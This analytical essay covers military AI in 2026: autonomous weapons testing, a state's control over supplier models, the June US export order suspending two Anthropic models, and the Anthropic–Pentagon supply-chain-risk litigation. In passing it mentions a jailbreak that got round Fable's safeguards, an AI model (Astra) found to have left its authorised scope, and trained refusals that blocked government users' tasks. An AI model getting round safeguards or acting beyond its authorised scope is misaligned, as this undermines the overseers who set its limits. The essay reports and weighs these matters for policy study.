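The command does not exist yet. Vincent writes that creating one requires authorisation in law, while the National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Both say that some of the powers Hegseth wants, particularly over budgets and buying, may depend on Congress. According to the November memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command, with its own budget line and authority over operational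 testing.

On 1 October the US Army's acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and missiles, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, to be fielded by the 2028 fiscal year. Just Security mentions another US effort, Project Whiplash, to develop autonomous armed jet skis, which could eventually become fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon plans to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity under Project Agincourt, according to a letter by West and Strasiser quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a better test than a supplier's marketing, but it is weaker for weapons that select targets after losing contact. Such a drone sends back no video, so its unit may never learn what it hit unless something else is watching. A count of confirmed successes would miss many cases in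 which the drone misidentified its target. Exercises can reveal these errors if the testers cut the link and put civilian vehicles on the range.

Some programmes may not track their systems at all after fielding them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This may be partly because some of the projects were at an early stage.

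Ukraine's defence ministry describes its policy as using AI to support human operators, who still order each attack by its new interceptor drones. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the Zaporizhzhia investigation appeared, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, no deaths from those attacks have been reported.

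Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. "Autonomous mode" could mean that an operator chose the soldiers and the drone then locked on to them, or that software chose people as targets, which the ICRC wants states to ban. The fuel storage in Crimea is a different case, because a storage tank does not move and planners could have selected it before launch. Ukraine may have used it as an easy first test of software intended for moving targets.

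## National control compared with reliance on an outside supplier

A drone that carries its own recognition model and has no antenna keeps flying even if its suppliers object. A headquarters that queries a language model in a supplier's data centre is far more exposed, because the supplier can change the model overnight and the supplier's government can cut off the service, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

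In a sovereign architecture, the state that uses a system controls the model version, the limits, the logs, the hosting and the final authorisation. External dependence means relying on a supplier or foreign state that can change or withhold a part the system needs. The model's country of origin does not determine which arrangement a state has. A French ministry that used a French company's model over the public internet would control neither the version nor the hosting, while NATO says it runs the American-built Maven on its own servers.

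### What a state has to control

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's authority over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

- Policy: which outputs may inform which actions. A port might let a camera label sound an alarm but not release a gun.
- Routing: which model or reviewer handles each task, and what takes over if that one fails.
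- Version: when to replace a model, keep it unchanged or go back to an earlier one.
- Constraints: what the system refuses to do, and when it must pass a question to someone more senior.
- Audit: the logs, and the record of where the data came from.
- Action: final approval before anyone acts on a recommendation, especially one to use force.

A state can have final approval, which is what most people mean by human control, and still lack the other parts of control. If a supplier's update stops the port's recognition model from reporting faint objects, the commander still approves every shot but doesn't know about the drones that no longer appear on the screen.

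Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can shape military choices without any power of command. In policy injection, the supplier writes refusals and usage limits into the model or the contract. In version drift, it changes the model or its filters, and even an improvement may alter which mistakes the model makes. Withdrawal leverage is the power to suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access, which affects negotiations even if the supplier never uses it. Audit asymmetry arises when only the supplier can see why the model refused a request or changed an answer. In normative drift, staff adapt to the product and gradually stop asking for what it refuses or does badly. This is probably the hardest of the five to notice because it can happen without anyone making a decision.

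This paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It promotes a design called the Energetic Paradigm but withholds the internal methods as trade secrets, so readers cannot check whether the design works. Its lists are most useful as questions to settle before signing a contract. They leave out hardware, even though a state that controls all six elements can still run out of chips.

Wei and Shu propose asking whether a mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A headquarters can easily test this by switching the model off halfway through an exercise without warning the staff.

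### Four arrangements

A state can use a large model in four main ways. It can call the model over the internet through a public API. It can have the supplier run the model on a classified network, as eight companies agreed to do for the Pentagon in May 2026. It can run a copy of the weights on its own hardware. Or it can use a model that a government body or national company has trained. The table shows the usual arrangement in each case, though contracts vary.

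| Question | Public API | Supplier-run model on a classified network | Weights on state hardware | Nationally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the limits? | The supplier, at any time | The supplier, subject to the contract; the state can add its own gate | The state, except for habits that training put into the weights | The state, or the national company it relies on |
| Who sees the data? | The supplier, and governments with legal power over it | The state, and the supplier's cleared staff if they have access | The state | The state, and any contractor it admits |
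| What happens when the link or contract ends? | Service stops at once | The model can run without the internet, but support and the right to use it may end | The model keeps running and slowly goes out of date; the licence may lapse | The model keeps running, but improvement stops if the developer fails |
| Who can audit? | Anyone with access can test the outputs; only the supplier can inspect the model | State testers, as far as the contract allows | State testers, who can examine the weights but perhaps not the training data | State testers, who can also examine the training data if the developer kept it |
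| How do updates arrive? | The supplier installs them, sometimes without notice | The supplier delivers them and the state clears them for the network | The supplier provides a new file, which the state tests and installs | National developers make them, at whatever pace they can manage |

The supplier of a public API may also keep what users send. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This is a reasonable precaution for a public service, but a military planner's questions can reveal upcoming operations.

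Storing data at home does not give a country full control over it if the supplier is foreign. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* cites a warning from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, that US law applies to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. American authorities could therefore demand data that these companies store in Britain.

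A supplier that runs a model on a state's classified network may still be the only party able to repair it or explain a refusal. Because the state owns and guards the site, this arrangement is easily mistaken for national control of the model. A state that holds the weights is much better protected against a sudden cut-off, since nobody outside can delete a file on a disconnected machine. But the model must be retrained to learn about new drones, and a state without people who can do this will still need the supplier, though less urgently.

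A country that trains its own model does not depend on a foreign supplier for it, but may still depend on a private domestic company, which can refuse work, go bankrupt or be sold to a foreign buyer. One headquarters may also use several arrangements, such as a nationally trained recognition model for its guns and an American language model for its reports. It should therefore assess each component separately, beginning with those that can stop or start the use of force.

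### When a check needs an answer from outside

Runtime verification checks a system while it operates, before it may act. The port battery's gate runs entirely on site, so it doesn't need a reply from anyone else. In a different design, a supplier's server abroad would have to confirm before each shot that the battery is running licensed software within the agreed uses.

The supplier then has a veto over every shot, and each request reveals when and where the battery is about to fire. An enemy also gains new targets, including the cable, the login system and the server. A false "yes" could be as dangerous as no answer, so the server must sign its replies and the battery must check the signatures.

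The gate also needs a limit on how long it waits. The first drone at the port flew at 45 metres a second and left the operator at most 38 seconds to object. If the gate tries three times and waits five seconds for an answer each time, it uses 15 of those seconds, and the drone comes 675 metres closer.

Suppliers usually describe reliability as availability, the share of time that a service works. Availability of 99.9 per cent allows about 8.8 hours of outage in a year of 8,760 hours. If a request must pass through five components with that availability, and they fail independently, the chain works about 99.5 per cent of the time, and the expected outage rises to almost 44 hours a year.

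A service's average availability over a year is a poor guide in war, because the enemy chooses when to cut the link. A base could suffer 26 raids of 20 minutes each, lose the service throughout each one, and still record 99.9 per cent availability for the year. Even an excellent commercial record has usually been earned in peacetime. A military contract therefore needs a separate requirement for service during an attack, and exercises in which someone jams the link.

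Designers have to choose what happens when a remote check gets no answer. The system can block the action (fail closed), allow it without the check (fail open), or switch to a simpler check on site (local fallback).

In a hypothetical outage, a battery's software makes 50 requests to fire, 45 at enemy drones and five at other objects. The outside check would have passed all 45 correct requests and stopped four of the five wrong ones. The less accurate local check passes 40 correct requests and stops three wrong ones.

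| Arrangement | Enemy drones engaged | Wrong objects engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check working | 45 | 1 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 0 |
| Fail open | 45 | 5 |
| Local fallback | 40 | 2 |

Failing closed is the right choice when a system is used to attack a warehouse, but when it controls the guns defending a base, failing closed lets an enemy disarm them by cutting a cable, unless the crew can fire by other means. Wei and Shu accept that failing closed may be safer than failing open, but they call a system that always fails closed "strategically brittle" if it has no replacement path.

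Failing open is hard to justify for weapons, because whoever breaks the link also removes the check. It makes sense for a map display, which can keep showing tracks if it marks them as unchecked. Air defence against fast threats generally needs a local fallback. Its limits should be narrower than normal, such as a smaller sector and a shorter list of targets, because it has less information. Crews also have to practise with it before a real outage.

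The outside service can also give its answer in advance, for example by signing a permit every hour that covers the night's limits and stays valid for six hours. The battery checks the signature with a key it already holds, so it needs no link when it fires. If the link fails, the latest permit has at least five hours left. But if the service discovers a serious fault and tries to withdraw permission, the battery may go on firing for up to six hours. A permit also only postpones a supplier's veto. To remove the veto, a state has to put its own office in charge of signing.

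Keeping a second model ready requires compatible outputs and separate testing. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into a common format so that staff can replace one model with another. This lets staff connect the new model, but its scores may not be comparable, since 0.85 from one model may be as reliable as 0.6 from another. A gate that triggers above 0.85 therefore needs a new threshold and new tests for each model, and staff should do that work before the first model fails.

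### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Fable was the public version, and Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, according to Computer Weekly.

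The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards that could give users Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found the jailbreak. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, said that the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which left customers unable to judge how long the ban might last.

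In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos to "trusted" US organisations, according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The ban had lasted 18 days. A service that promised 99.9 per cent availability would be allowed that much downtime over about 49 years.

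Allies objected quickly. The order overshadowed the AI talks at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where President Emmanuel Macron called it "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI for itself. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". The European Commission warned that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

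Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). It was refused even though its own AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

Diplomats also discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the partners could be countries or companies, and that delegates raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that a White House official would say only that Washington had "an open line of communication" with its allies. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks.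 Lifting the order made an exemption less urgent, but Washington could still issue another order.

None of these reports describes a military unit losing a working system. Both models were only days old, so few armed forces could have depended on them yet. The episode is better evidence of a state's power to cut off a service than of the damage a cut-off would do in war.

National Law Review points out that organisations whose software automatically adopts the latest model were most exposed. Software fixed to an older Anthropic model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Keeping software on a set version takes little effort and would have been enough in June, but it would not help against an order that also covered older models.

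A second American supplier may not be an independent backup either. Gold reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Switching between suppliers would protect a headquarters against one company's decisions, but not if the US government restricted both.

The wording would cause particular trouble in a multinational headquarters. A British officer on exchange with a US command is a foreign national inside the United States. Under an order like this one, that officer could not lawfully use a tool available to American colleagues, even with the necessary clearances.

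### French, British and Australian policy

France has gone furthest of the three towards its own models. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) describes a strategy, adopted in 2024, of relying on domestic technology and networks. That year, France also set up AMIAD, a defence ministry agency for AI. Late in 2024, the ministry launched GenIAI, a platform that gives staff language models on its secure internal network and has reached more than 100,000 users. The ministry favours models from the French company Mistral over those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

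GenIAI's services include translation, document summaries and administrative help. These are sensible first uses, but GenIAI's popularity does not show that French models are ready for targeting. AMIAD is also working on Pendragon, a project for a combat unit of autonomous robots. Pendragon will be a harder test of what France can build without foreign software.

The limits of French independence are clearest in ASGARD, the defence ministry's AI supercomputer, which has operated since September 2025. The French telecoms company Orange manages its software, and France fully controls its operation. But the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it, and it runs on Nvidia chips. RSIS calls this "bounded sovereignty". France could keep using the machine if relations with Washington broke down, but would struggle to replace it. After the June order, Macron promised more money for French AI as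 insurance against a breakdown in cooperation.

British policy relies more on bargaining power. When Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether dependence on US companies had created a critical vulnerability, Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not directly address the security question. Computer Weekly quotes her describing a plan to offer "technologies that no one else can do without". The idea is that Britain will keep its access to foreign models if foreigners need something from Britain. This is cheaper than building everything at home, but the "zero chance" reply suggests that Britain did not have enough to bargain with in June.

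*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) asks whether the country is ready to be cut off from the latest technology. Britain already has a similar dependence in its nuclear deterrent. Only the British prime minister can authorise the use of its Trident missiles, but Britain does not fully control their supply, because they come from a pool shared with the United States, which also maintains them. A model accessed through an API would stop working as soon as the supplier ended access, whereas missiles already aboard a submarine would not stop working when a maintenance contract ended.

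Access became a concern again in September. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani report relaying claims from British government sources, says AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it, and Anthropic declined to comment. AISI did receive early access to OpenAI's Astra. The report adds that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

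Australia mostly buys from American companies and asks them to build in Australia. In 2024 it chose Amazon Web Services to build a Top Secret cloud there for defence and intelligence, for about A$2 billion. In 2025 it ordered Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines for A$1.7 billion from the Australian arm of Anduril, which builds them in Sydney. Local hosting and production protect Australia against a cut cable or a delayed ship, but less so against a US government order to the parent company.

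Australia's 2024 defence industry strategy lists both autonomous systems and testing, certification and assurance among its seven sovereign priorities. The latter may be the best investment for a country of Australia's size, because testers who can find where an imported system fails can set its limits themselves, even if nobody in the country could have built it.

### The case against full independence

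Full independence would leave most states with weaker models. The Decoder quotes Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, as saying that Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts that Europe can develop competitors to Mythos or Fable. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the European Commission concedes in its action plan of 7 July that most frontier capabilities come from outside the EU.

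How much a country loses by using an older model depends on the task. A ministry can translate documents with last year's model, but defending a network is much harder when the attacker has a better one. No European bank had access to Mythos when the June order came. A commander who refuses the best available tool to avoid depending on its supplier may lose more systems to attack than the supplier would have switched off.

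Röttger proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. The plan needs those threats because a contract with Anthropic could not have stopped an order from the US government. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe should develop and run its own capable models, since US ones can be "shut off at any time". Both proposals would take years, so neither helps a headquarters that needs a fallback this winter.

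National models also cost more per user. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to its commercial model, while GenIAI has about 100,000 users. If two models cost the same to train, the training cost per user is a thousand times higher with 100,000 users than with 100 million. A national company can lower that cost by selling to civilians, but then it has to compete with American models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* finds that most European businesses still put performance first. Even Thales, a large French defence company, signed a partnership with Google in May for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany.

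These costs apply mainly to large language models. A recognition model that separates attack drones from survey drones is much smaller and can run on a computer beside the gun. Its quality depends heavily on the right images, which armed forces often collect themselves. Independence is therefore less expensive for software that has only seconds to act than for software that helps a planner write a report. A state with limited money should begin with the gate, the logs and the recognition models, and can rent a language model from a foreign supplier for advice that a person has time to check.

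Even the cheap parts of a nationally controlled AI system need chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts qualifying users with US headquarters, so a US cloud company may get chips for a data centre in Singapore more easily than a local firm could. That would favour the dependence that sovereignty policies aim to reduce.

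According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. France, Britain and Australia are not among the five countries, but Brazil now needs American permission for some of the hardware that the AI agents proposed for its armed forces might use. Spare chips can keep an existing system running for years, but they do not help a state train a larger model.

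Separate national systems can also make it harder for allies to fight together. If a French battery and a British one give the same aircraft different labels, somebody has to settle the disagreement before either fires. Wei and Shu argue that allies do not need identical models as long as they share formats for recording data origins, limits, logs and human approval. With shared formats, both headquarters would see both labels, but someone would still have to decide which was right.

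Some disagreement between allies' models is useful, however. In the official account of the Hornet shootdown, two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm each other's mistake. Allies whose models learned from different data would be less likely to repeat each other's errors. If every NATO member used the same model, the alliance would lose that benefit, though it would gain simpler training and fewer disagreements over the radio.

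A closed national system also gets less outside scrutiny. Researchers, customers and rival companies constantly test commercial models. OpenAI gave AISI, a foreign government body, access to Astra, which allowed AISI to find that Astra had left its authorised scope. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders publicly challenged the June order, partly because many people could examine Fable. A ministry that trains its own targeting model may show it to no one outside because it has good reasons to keep it secret. A supplier that objects to a military use can obstruct the state, but it can also act as a check because it is outside the chain of command and can refuse.

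## Whether a supplier may limit military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Department excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different laws, one for Anthropic and the other for the government.

### From contract to exclusion

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute in its statement of undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year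 agreement, worth up to $200 million, to help bring AI into the Department's work.

Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report from a conservative outlet, adds weapons development to the list. But the terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

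In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform, and the Department asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Department contract for AI services.

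On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk. He warned that the Department might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

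Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal exclusion on 3 March, and the Department's components had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the risk assessment behind the exclusion while leading the negotiations. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

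### NSPM-11

On 5 June, three months after the exclusion and while both court cases were pending, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that made the Department's position general policy. The assurance clause of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, "disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

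The clause covers what a supplier is able to do, so a promise never to use an off switch may not be enough. The memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", but a contract can only penalise a company for using the switch. Removing the switch takes a technical arrangement, such as running the model on a network the supplier cannot reach. Claude Gov seems to have met this part of the standard. According to the California court, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. A model that runs on the supplier's own servers, and that a headquarters uses over the internet, would not meet it.

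Trained refusals are harder to classify because they can block a use without anyone changing the model after delivery. The memorandum leaves unclear whether government approval would make such refusals acceptable, because its phrase about approval may apply only to modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also applies that phrase to disabling and degrading a system, so officials could test a refusal and accept it. This reading is more workable because commercial models usually come with some trained refusals.

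The memorandum also tells agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. The rule covers subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Federal contracts generally already allow termination for convenience, so the main change is that officials now have a duty to use it. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. One refusal during a negotiation is hardly a repeated pattern, but the agency head makes that judgement first.

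The presidential memorandum that ordered the revision of the directive on autonomous weapons also forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service. The ban does not address Anthropic's objection, which concerned surveillance that is lawful because legislators did not foresee it.

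### Two laws on supply chain risk

The government had excluded Anthropic under two laws. Each has its own definition of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
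| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Exclusion unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

The California court held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, so a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. Congress had passed the law out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the threat to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door. It conceded that Claude was technically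 no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

The Department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered, but the court found no such discussion. The Department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. The court also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

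None of this gives a supplier a right to military contracts. The court stressed that the Department may choose any AI vendor it likes, but objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

The challenge to the exclusion under § 4713 went directly to a federal appeals court, which refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

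In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". By that definition, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty", not merely a risk. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motive does not matter under the statute.

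The text of section 4713 gives the majority some support. The section applies to "any person", while the older law requires an adversary. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the listed acts, and "extract data" does not imply any particular motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review, she argued that the words before "otherwise manipulate" limit its meaning to subversive or deceptive acts. Lawyers read many lists this way. For example, a courthouse ban on "knives, guns and other items" would not cover coats. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

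Henderson's reading seems better than the majority's. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, then "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" add almost nothing, because both are ways of controlling a product. The majority's reading also covers ordinary business practice. National Law Review gives the examples of a company that can cut off an online service for nonpayment and a developer that can send out software updates. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

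The statute still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority applied this test lightly, accepting that Hegseth could choose complete exclusion over the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

### The same facts, read twice

The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions stopped government users from completing tasks. The California court examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

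Another event was a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation. In the D.C. Circuit's view, that question left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The California court noted that Michael had not identified any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Department before the exclusion that he did not object to it.

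On free speech, the D.C. majority reasoned that the Department had kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly called for limits on AI, so the contract dispute, rather than its speech, must have caused the exclusion. The California court drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that officials who were still willing to sign a contract could not have believed the company was a saboteur. Michael's memo supports both views, because it lists both Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

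The majority's theory does not match the original dispute well, because Anthropic's two bans were contract terms, while the finding of manipulation depends on how the company trains its model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment, and that the court relied instead on the company's training of the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. According to the California record, an update is a whole new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving it. Tests can miss a refusal if nobody tries the request that triggers it, so the fear of a future model with hidden limits has some basis, but it applies equally to every company that trains a model for the Department.

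### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three-judge panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept when the definition covers anyone able to update software.

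Two days later the full court had still not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. These cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but they do not show how many similar requests the court turned down.

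Until the court acts, the exclusion under § 4713 stays in force despite the California ruling, so contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the D.C. decision does not bar the company's products from the rest of the federal government.

### The argument for the state

The government's argument does not depend on either statute. It can be put like this:

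1. Elected leaders, and the officers who answer to them, decide how a state uses lawful force.
2. A supplier that can block a lawful use takes over part of that decision without answering to voters.
3. Forces in combat need tools that work as they expect.
4. So no supplier should be able to limit the lawful uses of a system that forces depend on.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the Department makes military decisions and private companies do not.

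The best objection is to the second argument. A company that declines to sell its product for a purpose does not stop the state from pursuing that purpose, because the state can buy from someone else, build its own system or manage without AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors to choose from, and if that was true, Anthropic had no veto.

The objection is weaker when forces rely on a single product, as Maven relied on Anthropic's language models until 2026, because a refusal can then delay an operation. But the Department created this dependence through its own purchasing, and a tested second supplier would have reduced it without requiring any company to accept all lawful uses. NSPM-11 itself orders agencies to bring in models from several vendors.

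The third premise is a strong argument against unexpected limits but a weak one against limits known in advance. A commander can plan around a use the contract bans from the start, as he does around a missile's range, but not around a model that unexpectedly refuses a task during a raid or a supplier whose permission he must seek. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans if the Department called the company in real time. The California court treated this as an offer to loosen the terms and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Even so, the arrangement would have been worse in practice than a flat ban, because an air-defence crew with 50 seconds to decide whether to fire has no time to call the company.

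The argument also depends heavily on what "lawful" covers. US law does not require a person to approve each engagement, and the Department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A contract for all lawful uses therefore lets the executive branch set most of the limits. Congress, which is also elected, could write a limit into law that would bind the Department and every supplier without giving any company a veto.

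### The argument for the supplier

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its refusal, one about reliability and one about conscience:

1. A maker may know of ways its product fails that the buyer does not.
2. It is wrong to supply a product for a use in which the maker expects it to kill people by mistake.
3. Nobody has a duty to supply a product for a use they believe is wrong, provided the state can meet its essential needs in some other way.
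4. So a maker may decline uses for which its product is unreliable, or which it believes are wrong.

If a later version of Claude passed demanding tests for use in autonomous weapons, the argument from reliability would no longer apply, but the argument from conscience could remain. Amodei argued mainly from reliability when he discussed weapons, but Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

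The Department can answer the reliability argument by saying that it tests models itself and knows its own missions, while Anthropic cannot see what users type. Anthropic knows how the model tends to fail, and the Department knows the weather, the enemy and the rules of engagement, so neither can be sure that Claude would work in targeting until someone has tested it there.

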